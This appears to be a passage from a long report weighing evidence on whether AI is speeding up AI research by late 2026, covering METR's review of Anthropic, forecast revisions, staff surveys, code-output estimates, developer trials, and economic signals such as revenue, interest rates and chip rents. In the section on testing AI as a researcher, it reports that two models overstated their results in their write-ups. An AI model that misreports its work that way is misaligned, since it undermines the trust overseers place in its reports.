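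Another question is whether the trend changed or Anthropic just made one large jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart without the smaller Sonnet models. The remaining points fitted a jump at Claude Mythos together with a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had argued only against a jump with no change in the trend, and its case was fairly strong because the newest unreleased models continued the rise. On dprkay's reading, progress still sped up, but by less than the headline figure.

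These results make some acceleration at Anthropic likely. A factor of 2 is a reasonable central estimate, but the results can't rule out 1.3, which would be much less remarkable. On the previous section's assumptions, an overall speedup of 1.3 times requires researchers to be a little over twice as productive, while 2 times requires them to be about seven times as productive, even before ideas become harder to find.

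### How much of it came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, and stressed that this was quite uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025.

One researcher interviewed said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI's help they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of it was due to AI. METR found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers had seen early signs of such contributions.

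Discussing METR's finding in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic's speed-up could instead be the same gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. Most of the 2024 acceleration on Epoch's index came from OpenAI. Anthropic's trend didn't change until late 2025, when it also became about twice as steep. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, which were too weak at the time.

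That would make the acceleration real but mostly unrelated to AI doing research. OpenAI's models also show that a new training method can raise the pace for a long time, so a year of faster progress at Anthropic doesn't show that AI caused it. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before its trend changed, which weakens this explanation, but it may have greatly expanded that kind of training only later.

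Anthropic credited human researchers with an important part of the rise. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a passage in which the company attributed the identifiable gains in Claude Mythos Preview to human research, and said the researchers had made them without significant help from the AI of the time. That model appeared in the spring of 2026, so METR can still be right that AI accounted for most of the speed-up by October.

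METR was well placed to test the rival explanation because, according to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it received measurements of reinforcement learning and of the training compute used in each domain. But Anthropic redacted the reasons for the 80% estimate, so outsiders can't tell how well the evidence supported that explanation. Future changes in Anthropic's index should help them decide. If Anthropic adopted a better method late, the index should keep rising at about 29 points a year or slow down. If AI is responsible, and its help is growing faster than the problems are getting harder, the index's rise should steepen again.

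### The AI Futures Project's revision

The AI Futures Project treated METR's findings as the most important single reason to shorten its forecasts. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI, an outcome they had given a less than 4% chance in August. One way to credit AI with 80% of a doubling is to raise 2 to the power 0.8, which gives a similar figure of 1.74. The speed-up is five months ahead of the acceleration in *AI 2027*.

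The group published its revision five days after METR's assessment and warned that it might contain modelling errors. It used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated R&D tasks | Late 2027 |
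| Extend the growth in uplift per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

When the group also required AI's effect to have been only 1.2-fold in May 2026, this ruled out some of the fastest simulations, so the full model gave a later date. Taking everything into account, all the forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had put the odds of this happening before 2029 at even. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

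The agreement between the dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods rely on METR's estimate, reports by Anthropic's staff or Anthropic's own automation figures. If the company's acceleration came from a training method it had adopted late, several of the dates would be wrong for the same reason.

A very surprising measurement should also raise some doubt about the measurement. Suppose METR would be ten times as likely to report what it did if AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more than if it had not. Starting from a 4% chance, the probability of such a speed-up would rise to only about 29%. The group had good reasons to go above 29%, since it no longer trusted the model that produced the 4%, and there was other evidence of fast progress. But keeping only the simulations that match METR's estimate comes close to treating a tentative figure as known.

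The result changed Mowshowitz's forecast only slightly because he had already expected a large acceleration, and he thought people who made large revisions had started from mistaken forecasts. According to him, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) described the evidence's limits but still considered the central finding important, partly because METR had found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

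### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind's evidence suggests a much smaller effect. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that the company had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

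This is direct evidence against every leading company's progress having already doubled in speed. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI helps researchers. If AI made DeepMind's researchers twice as productive, overall progress would be only about 25% faster on the previous section's assumptions, and a few models scoring above or below the trend could hide that. The index would also look steady if AI's help merely offset the problems getting harder.

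A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the lab, seemed to take a different view. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, published by The News International in November 2026, reported that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. He may have been thinking of newer models, or he may have meant any use of AI to help build the next model, including writing code. An interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but DeepMind measured the trend itself, and outsiders can't check that either.

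Anthropic may also be using AI more effectively than DeepMind. In that case METR's estimate would be right about Anthropic but a poor guide to the industry. Forecasts of when the first company will automate research would then depend mainly on Anthropic, but forecasts that depend on several companies doing so would change less.

### Testing AI as a researcher

Researchers can also give AI a research problem and see how well it does. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the human method and still did not fully solve the problem.

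Kirgis and colleagues found a similar weakness in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). Agents worked on two research questions with unpublished answers and did all the engineering themselves. The researchers who originally studied the questions rejected both results.

These failures are consistent with a large speed-up at Anthropic, where METR found that AI was mostly helping people, not replacing them. Someone who knows which method to try can benefit enormously from an agent that builds and tests it in an afternoon, even if the agent would never have thought of it. Epoch also set a high standard by choosing a method that had succeeded, out of all those that people had tried. Many human researchers would probably fail to match it with the same budget.

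The strongest evidence that AI is getting better at research judgement comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026). It gave Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 recruited experts eight open-ended AI research tasks. They designed experiments and drew conclusions, but the same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so their own coding skill didn't affect the results. Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task.

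The models' efficiency on these tasks had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that growth was smooth, they first matched the best expert attempts only three or four months before Opus 5.5. Greenblatt's agents, which were bad at choosing between ideas in early 2026, predate that point, so the two findings may show how quickly this skill improved.

TasteVal is also relevant to the shortage of chips, because an AI that learns the same thing with less than half the compute has the same effect as having more than twice as many chips for experiments. But the benchmark has only eight tasks, and they have to be short enough for people to finish and for someone to score. Choosing the next experiment on a given problem is also easier than deciding which problem is worth months of work, and nobody has shown that AI is good at deciding that.

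### What staff say about their own productivity

Asking researchers how much AI helps them takes little effort, and their answers can cover the thinking and planning that counts of code leave out. But to answer, researchers have to imagine doing the same work without AI, and they may not have worked that way for months.

METR's trial with experienced open-source developers, which ran from February to June 2025, showed how badly developers can misjudge AI's effect on their speed. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools. The developers took about 20% longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR (2026) put this overestimate at 40 percentage points in a report on a later survey, and added that surveys had generally found larger productivity gains than field experiments.

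The trial shows that people can think AI is speeding them up when it is slowing them down. It does not prove that AI slows people down today, because the tools have improved greatly since early 2025 and the developers in the trial knew their projects very well, which left AI less to add.

The figure of 12 from Anthropic's staff came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, which METR considered very loose evidence. Someone who thinks AI cut their time by 20% when it actually added 20% is off by a factor of 1.5. If Anthropic's staff exaggerated by the same factor, their uplift would be 8 rather than 12, which is still very high. But that error was measured when AI had little effect, so it may be a poor guide to the error when AI has a large effect.

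More formal surveys have had problems too. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Redwood Research made a similar complaint about a later result in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and asked Anthropic to publish the question and say how long respondents spent answering. Without the question, a reader can't tell whether "four times as productive" means four times as much research or four times as much code.

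### Counting code

The share of code that AI writes is a very poor measure of research speed, though companies can track it without relying on anyone's opinion. A programmer who types no code may still spend the day explaining what to build and checking the result. Tom's Hardware reported that by the middle of 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. Google DeepMind's AI also wrote most of the company's code, but the company's progress had not noticeably changed.

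The amount of code per person is somewhat more informative. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported an eightfold increase but called it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. Kwa's analysis is the most careful attempt to estimate the true gain. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and code and other work matter equally, eight times as much code makes them √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

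Kwa found that this result depends little on how well extra code substitutes for thinking. If it is a poor substitute, researchers would want to spend less time coding, so coding must have become perhaps 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times as much code. That leaves them much more time for everything else. If it is a good substitute, they would move almost all their time into coding, and each hour must have become only about four times as productive. The uplift is between about 2 and 4 in both cases, and close to 2.8 across most of the plausible range.

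The larger uncertainty is how much of the code is useful. Kwa's allowance for longer code, which lowers the uplift to about 2, comes from METR's 2025 trial, where ten developers who worked both with and without AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use it. A colleague suggested that half of the remaining code might have very little value. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long as necessary and half of the rest is worthless, the increase in useful code falls from eightfold to 2.7-fold, and the uplift falls to 1.6.

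The timing of the increase suggests that longer code can't explain most of it. Output per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code. It then rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI-written code would have had to become far more verbose within six months to explain this rise, and Kwa saw little sign of that. It is harder to rule out worthless programs as an explanation, because people write more of them as code gets easier to produce.

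Results on individual coding tasks can mislead even more. Anthropic regularly tests how much its models can speed up some training code. Tom's Hardware reported that the best speed-up rose from about three times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. The models got much better at this one skill, but Anthropic's research obviously didn't become 17 times as fast over those eleven months.

### Why the trials stopped working

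A randomised trial compares how long similar tasks take with and without AI, which avoids relying on people's opinions or counting useless code as progress. METR began its second such trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. By February 2026, METR had concluded that the results were unreliable, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

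The main problem was that many developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, so it was hard to tell how long they had spent on any one task.

Developers who did take part were also selective about their tasks. One told METR (2026) that they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand, because the trial might require them to work without AI. Suppose a developer has one task like that and another that takes 20 hours either way. AI reduces the total from 40 hours to 22, making the developer 1.8 times as fast. If only the second task enters the trial, the measured speedup is zero.

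Trials that compare work with and without AI are least useful when AI helps most, because that is when people most dislike giving it up. Their reluctance probably makes AI's effect look too small in trials, while surveys tend to make it look too large. A company could avoid some of this bias by requiring a random group of staff to work without AI for a week. But few companies in a close race would accept the delay, and a week is too short to show whether the research itself got better.

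### Comparing the measurements

On the previous section's assumptions about how researchers' productivity affects overall progress, the different kinds of evidence give these results:

| Evidence | Period | Result | Overall pace (1 = old pace) |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's developer trial | February–June 2025 | Tasks took 20% longer | 0.95 |
| Anthropic's code output | April–June 2026 | Researchers 1.6 to 2.8 times as productive | 1.2 to 1.4 |
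| Anthropic's staff polls | October 2026 | Work 12 times as fast | 2.5 |
| Anthropic's index | Year to October 2026 | Scores rose 1.9 times as fast | 1.9 |
| Google DeepMind's index | Up to October 2026 | Steady rise | About 1 |

The rows cover different people and dates, so they needn't agree. The first three count only AI's effect on labour, while the indices include every cause of progress. The developers in the trial were also not doing AI research. Even so, the comparison shows that Anthropic's code output in the spring was not enough by itself to suggest a doubling by the autumn. A 1.7-fold speed-up from AI requires researchers to be nearly five times as productive. Either AI's help grew very quickly over the summer, much of that help was with work other than coding, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thought.

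Capability trends are the best of these measures for judging how fast AI is improving, because they measure results instead of activity, but they are poor evidence of why it is improving at that rate. Tadepalli's argument about experiment compute applies here too. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies can also speed up research by giving their researchers more chips. Separating the causes requires comparing headcount, compute and algorithmic gains, which is largely the evidence Anthropic redacted.

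### What outsiders can see, and how late

People outside the companies can track the benchmark scores of released models, but a change of pace takes time to show up in them. Anthropic's new rate adds only a little over one extra point a month, so even a doubling takes perhaps half a year of releases to stand out clearly from the variation between individual models. Any time Anthropic spends using a model internally before releasing it adds to that delay.

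Companies' statements can give earlier warning, but their wording matters. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just under 2. In that version, Anthropic said the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but a reader could have taken it to mean a factor of 1.2.

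METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days later. If Anthropic was progressing at 1.9 times its old pace, it made as much progress in those 113 days as it would previously have made in about seven months.

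Outsiders who trusted Anthropic's numbers could have seen most of the acceleration about six weeks before METR confirmed it. In late September, as Mowshowitz pointed out, Anthropic estimated a pace at least 1.5 times the old one in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. A later document for one of its Haiku models put the figure at about 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 came from adding newer internal models. Independent evidence didn't arrive until November, and outsiders still couldn't examine most of it.

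The delay will matter more if research speeds up further. If a company is moving three times as fast as before, a four-month lag hides as much progress as it used to make in a year.

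## What the economy and markets show, and how late

AI companies keep their best evidence private, but anyone can look up productivity, employment and interest rates. These figures also measure AI's effect on the world, which is what defines transformative AI. In late 2026 they look fairly normal. How much that counts against short timelines depends on how soon capable AI would visibly change them.

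*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) discusses the gap between what models can do and the revenue they generate. Patel remarks that models are becoming impressive at the rate short timelines predict, but useful at the rate long timelines predict. He thinks the gap exists because models still lack abilities that most jobs require, while some others attribute it to the time organisations take to adopt anything new.

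### Why capable AI can change an economy slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that electric power had little effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station opened. Large gains came once owners had redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers.

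Organisations move even more slowly where mistakes can cause serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which in real use often meant the doctor had already spotted the sepsis. A few failures like that give hospitals good reason to test the next tool for a long time.

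The speed of adoption can determine whether a technology counts as transformative. Suppose AI could do half of all work at no cost, and the people who used to do it moved to the other half. Output would double. If that took ten years, it would add about 7% a year to growth, a rate no rich country has sustained. Over forty years it would add 1.7% a year, and economists would disagree about whether AI was the cause.

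AI can also do most of a job very well and still not replace the person doing it. Wiblin reports that on GDPval, OpenAI's test of well-specified computer tasks from 44 occupations, AI graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. On AA-Briefcase, which tests a month of messy work in fields such as product management, Fable completed every part of a task only about 3% of the time.

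An AI manager at a café in Stockholm was similarly uneven. It found an electricity supplier and managed two baristas tolerably well, but it ordered 120 eggs when the café had no way to cook them, and the café's cash fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. An owner who still has to pay someone to catch such mistakes saves much less than the AI's average performance suggests.

### Patel's argument about learning on the job

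Patel attributes the gap to models' inability to improve with practice as employees do. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described spending over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. The models were mediocre at these tasks and stayed that way. A model could pick up his preferences during a session but lost them when it ended.

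Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. No student would learn to play that way. Companies can train a model for a particular task, but most jobs involve many small tasks that differ between firms and from day to day. A biologist told him that her work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel argues that nobody will build a training programme for every such task in every laboratory, and that human employees don't need one.

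He therefore dismissed the slow-adoption explanation as "cope". Skilled immigrants fit into an economy quickly, and an AI that matched them should fit in faster, since it could read a company's files in minutes and an employer could copy one that had already done the job well. If firms aren't buying such labour, the most likely reason is that no AI can provide it yet. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032.

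Events since then support half of this argument. When Claude Opus 4.5 made coding agents reliable enough, tens of thousands of programmers started using them within weeks, so adoption can be very fast once a tool works. But Wiblin points out that models became this much more useful, at least in programming, with no visible progress on learning on the job, the ability that Patel thought was missing.

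Kokotajlo and Greenblatt raised a different objection to the June essay. Kokotajlo agreed that learning on the job mattered but expected AI to be able to do it by the end of 2028. He thought this would take until 2032 without automated coding, and then automated research, to speed up the work. Greenblatt thought AI would probably automate AI research before it learned as efficiently as the best humans, by using far more practice and computing power to make up for learning less from each attempt. If they are right, AI's difficulty with learning on the job might keep it out of most offices without much delaying the research that fixes the problem. Patel found this implausible in December 2025 but has since moved to much shorter timelines.

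### Two readings of a normal economy

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people to use those products, and they see limits on the speed of each. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so developers have to adapt products sector by sector and sometimes firm by firm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because each round of improvement needed safe experience on real roads. As AI takes over more tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more of their time specifying what it should do and checking the results.

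They say this argument holds even if progress in AI methods speeds up without limit. Forecasters with short timelines disagree most with this claim. An AI company can use its newest model for research the day it is ready, without waiting for a regulator or for customers to reorganise. If that speeds up research enough, the AI that eventually reaches hospitals and law firms may be able to do most of the adapting itself. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a related objection, that a gradual start does not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

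Both views predict an economy in 2026 that looks roughly as it does, so the absence of a boom barely helps to choose between them. They make different predictions about what comes next:

| What to watch | If adoption sets the pace | If automated AI research comes first |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress inside the companies | May speed up, with little effect outside | Speeds up well before the economy does |
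| Time from a new ability to its wide use | Stays long with each new generation of models | Shrinks as models need less help to fit in |
| Medicine, law and government | Change over decades | Change late, then quickly |
| Whole jobs | People move into directing and checking AI | AI takes over entire jobs soon after it automates research |

The rapid spread of coding agents fits the right-hand column, but programmers are unusually easy to win over to AI. They like new tools, they can test the output, and a bug in a draft program rarely hurts anyone. Equally rapid adoption by accountants or hospital managers would be much stronger evidence.

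Both views can also be right, but about different milestones. AI might automate AI research in 2028 but not transform the world until the 2040s. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect transformative AI later, but it is weak evidence that AGI will be late.

### Whether fast growth would come first

Paul Christiano made the best-known prediction that the economy would provide a warning. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He reasoned that before anyone built extremely powerful AI, someone would build slightly worse AI, which would already be valuable enough for people to use everywhere.

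An economy that doubles in four years grows by an average of 19% a year. The world economy grows at about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years. If Christiano is right, ordinary growth today is some evidence that the most extreme changes are not about to start.

The warning could be shorter than four years, though. Growth of 5%, 10%, 20% and then 45% doubles output in four years, and the first of those years would look like a good recovery from a recession. Growth of 10% would be unmistakable, but by then only two years might remain before output doubles in a single year.

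In scenarios such as *AI 2027*, most of the acceleration happens first inside AI companies. AI that is nearly good enough to automate research may not yet suit most other businesses, and a company short of chips may use them for its own experiments rather than for customers. The extra capability then builds up inside AI companies, which contribute almost nothing to world output.

The order of events in 2026 fits these scenarios a little better. By METR's estimate, Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed by October, while the wider economy had barely changed. But Christiano's prediction has not failed, because world output has not come close to doubling in a year, and AI slightly worse than what the companies use internally is selling extremely well.

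### Productivity, jobs and use at work

US workers outside farming and government produced 2.4% more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). In that quarter alone, productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. Output grew at the same rate, while hours worked did not increase.

One strong quarter is very weak evidence of an AI boom. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) had reported the bureau's first estimate of this figure a month earlier, and a routine revision moved it by 1.3 percentage points. Manufacturing productivity fell. Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by an average of 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle. But the current period began three years before ChatGPT, and its average is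 close to the 2.2% average since 1947.

AI's expected effect so far is small enough to go unnoticed in these numbers. Todd estimates that 5.7% of work tasks were done with AI's help at the end of 2025, while most forecasters had expected 4%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate for August 2024, which implied that AI saved about a quarter of the time on the work where people used it. If that still held, AI would have raised productivity by about 1.4% in total, or less than half a percentage point a year since ChatGPT appeared. Todd forecasts that the share of tasks will reach 12% by 2027. On the same assumption, that would add another 1.6%, which might be just large enough to notice.

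GDP could also rise because companies are building data centres, which count towards output as soon as they are built, whether or not anyone finds the AI useful. Wiblin estimates that the industry will invest about $600 billion in 2026, or 2% of the US economy, although some of that will go abroad or on imported chips. Output per hour in the rest of the economy is therefore a better sign of AI's usefulness than total GDP.

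Employment hasn't changed much either. Narayanan and Kapoor note substantial job losses in a few occupations, such as copywriting and translation, but Todd finds no large effect on employment overall, as most forecasters expected. Workers' share of output fell to 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. Widespread automation would lower that share, so it is worth following, but many other things can lower it too.

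### AI companies' revenue

Revenue is a much earlier signal than GDP, because it measures what customers will pay for AI before the total is large enough to affect GDP. Several revenue forecasts have already proved too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but according to Todd, the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

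That counts against the claim that AI is becoming useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. In December 2025 Patel expected models to bring in hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, and the two companies may reach that level three or four years early. But his larger comparison still holds, because knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year and AI companies' revenue is still a few hundred times smaller than the wages their products would have to replace.

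Revenue of $100 billion is about 0.3% of the US economy. If it quadrupled every year, it would reach 1.3% after one year and more than 5% after two. Someone who waits for AI to stand out in national accounts might therefore notice its growth only a year or two later than someone who watches revenue, but a lot could happen in that time.

Extrapolating the revenue itself is unsafe. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $47 billion in May 2026, after growing for five and a half months at a rate that would multiply it by 85 in a year. Taking world output as about $120 trillion, the date at which Anthropic's revenue would equal it depends almost entirely on which growth rate one picks:

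| Growth in a year | Where the rate comes from | Revenue equals world output |
|---|---|---|
| 85 times | Anthropic, the months to May 2026 | Early 2028 |
| 10 times | Anthropic's longer-run rate | Late 2029 |
| 4 times | The top of OpenAI's usual range | Early 2032 |

None of the three dates is plausible as a forecast, and revenue had already fallen below the steepest trend by September. If Anthropic's revenue had kept growing 85-fold a year, it would have reached about $207 billion by then. It was actually about $65 billion, which implies that growth since May had slowed to about 2.6-fold a year.

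Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had given reasons to expect something like this. The leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total would grow faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it, even if neither company's growth sped up. Some of Anthropic's growth also came from winning customers who would otherwise have gone to OpenAI, which can't continue once Anthropic has most of the market. Both companies' sales are also limited by the number of chips they have to run their AI.

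The slowdown since May therefore doesn't show that AI has stopped becoming more useful, because a company that is short of chips may turn customers away. So a few months of revenue are a poor basis for a forecast in either direction.

### What interest rates should do

Bond markets might give an earlier sign of transformative AI than revenue, since investors can act on what they expect years before it happens. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in January 2023. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer soon, or to kill everyone. Borrowers would then have to offer more interest to attract savings, so either expectation should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation.

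In a standard version of the theory:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + 2 × expected growth in consumption + yearly chance of extinction − an allowance for uncertainty

Under a common assumption about how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, interest rates should rise by 2 percentage points for each additional point of expected growth. If investors became sure that growth would rise from 2% to 10%, rates should therefore rise by 16 points. Long-term real rates were low in 2023, so the three economists concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) develops their argument.

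A moderate chance of transformative AI has a much smaller effect, particularly on long bonds. Take the extreme case, in which AI makes a bond's final payment worthless to its owner, through either extinction or limitless wealth. A 25% chance of that before the bond matures lowers its price by 25%. Spread over the life of the bond, that adds surprisingly little to the yearly yield:

| Chance that AI makes the payment worthless | Added to a 10-year yield | Added to a 30-year yield |
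|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

If the theory is right, investors as a group clearly don't give such an extreme outcome a 50% chance of happening within ten years. But if they gave it a 10% chance within thirty years, that would be almost impossible to detect in the data. AI could also be transformative without making money worthless, and that would move yields less.

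Real rates have risen since the argument first appeared. Convex's *30Y Real Yield (TIPS) Forecast 2026* (2026) gives a 30-year US real yield of 2.71% on 1 June 2026, higher than on 99% of the days in Convex's records. Christensen and Rudebusch's *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (2026) reports that many estimates of the economy's underlying short-term real rate have risen about one percentage point since 2020.

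AI is only one possible cause of the rise in real interest rates. Government borrowing is another, and Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) points to big jumps in real yields after the American tariffs of 2025 and after the start of the US–Iran war. Even if AI caused a rise, that would not necessarily mean that investors expect transformative AI. A Reuters columnist suggested in 2026 that bond markets may be responding to the industry's spending plans. Borrowing hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres pushes up interest rates regardless of what the data centres achieve.

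### Bond yields when new models come out

One way to separate AI's effect on bond yields from other influences is to look at how yields move around the release of new models. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined 17 releases, and a July 2026 revision extended the sample to 30, from November 2022 to December 2025. The paper compared these movements with those around randomly chosen dates in the same years.

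Yields fell after the releases, the opposite of what the simple theory predicts for good news about AI. The average decline was more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and it lasted about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by whether the Metaculus date for general AI moved earlier or later around them. Yields fell mainly after the 17 releases when the date moved earlier, and didn't change significantly after the other 13.

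Taken literally, the standard theory implies that each release lowered investors' forecast of yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points, or by nearly 1.5 points over all 30. It is hard to believe that three years of rapid AI progress made investors that much more pessimistic about growth. They could instead have become less worried about extinction or less hopeful of limitless wealth. But neither change should affect the ratio of ordinary to inflation-linked bond prices, because both kinds of bond would be equally worthless in either outcome, and the ratio did change for long bonds.

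Economists have proposed several other explanations. In a model built by Caleb Maresca, AI makes shareholders rich while most people's wages suffer, so people who depend on wages want safe savings and accept less interest on them. According to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in this model jumps from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), used a different model and found that expecting transformative AI would raise interest rates.

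*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Lustig, Kung and Paron, 2026) suggests that faster growth would make it easier for the US government to repay its debt, so investors accept a lower yield on it. If so, the price of insurance against a US default should also fall around AI model releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in that price.

The theory also treats growth as more of the same goods. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth "is not really one thing". People who expect AI to let them buy things that don't exist yet, such as many more years of healthy life, might save more today instead of less.

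The pattern itself could still prove fragile. The result for the good-news releases held up in most of the checks, but not in the strictest one over the longer of the two periods studied. The S&P 500 and the share price of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, hardly moved after the releases, and it would be odd for AI news to move government bonds but not Nvidia's shares. Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields rose after releases of models that anyone can download and fell after releases of closed models. None of these explanations obviously predicts that difference.

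Interest rates are therefore weak evidence about timelines for now. Low rates in 2023 were a fair argument against being nearly certain that transformative AI would arrive soon, but economists no longer agree on whether AI should raise or lower rates. Investors who expect transformative AI soon also have limited reason to correct the market. If they bet on higher rates and wait for AI to prove them right, they collect their winnings when money matters least to them. They gain much more if other investors come to agree with them before then, but that might not happen until the evidence is plain to everyone.

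### The rent of an AI chip

Chip rents are easier to interpret. If AI could do a professional's work and chips were scarce, companies would bid chip rents up towards the value of the work the chips could do. In spring 2026 Todd estimated that an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, cost about $2 an hour to rent and could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. That is about 20 cents per AI worker-hour, compared with about $50 for an American office worker.

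The cost of computing normally falls by about 30% a year, but according to Wiblin, the rent of an H100 rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026, even though much better chips had come out. Demand for AI was growing faster than the supply of chips. But a 50% rise is small compared with a 250-fold gap, so customers were still very far from treating AI as a replacement for a professional. Supply problems can also raise rents, and a glut of chips could keep them low even if AI became very capable. If rents kept doubling while companies installed chips at a record rate, that would be hard to explain unless AI was taking over valuable work.

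## Signs that forecasters named in advance, and what happened

Predictions that people wrote down in advance are a fairer test than signs chosen in hindsight, which are easy to fit to whatever happened. Several sets of these predictions could be checked by the end of 2026. The software entrepreneur Steve Newman wrote one of the most useful sets in January 2025, when he tried to work out which observations would distinguish a short path to AGI from a long one.

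### Newman's slow and fast paths

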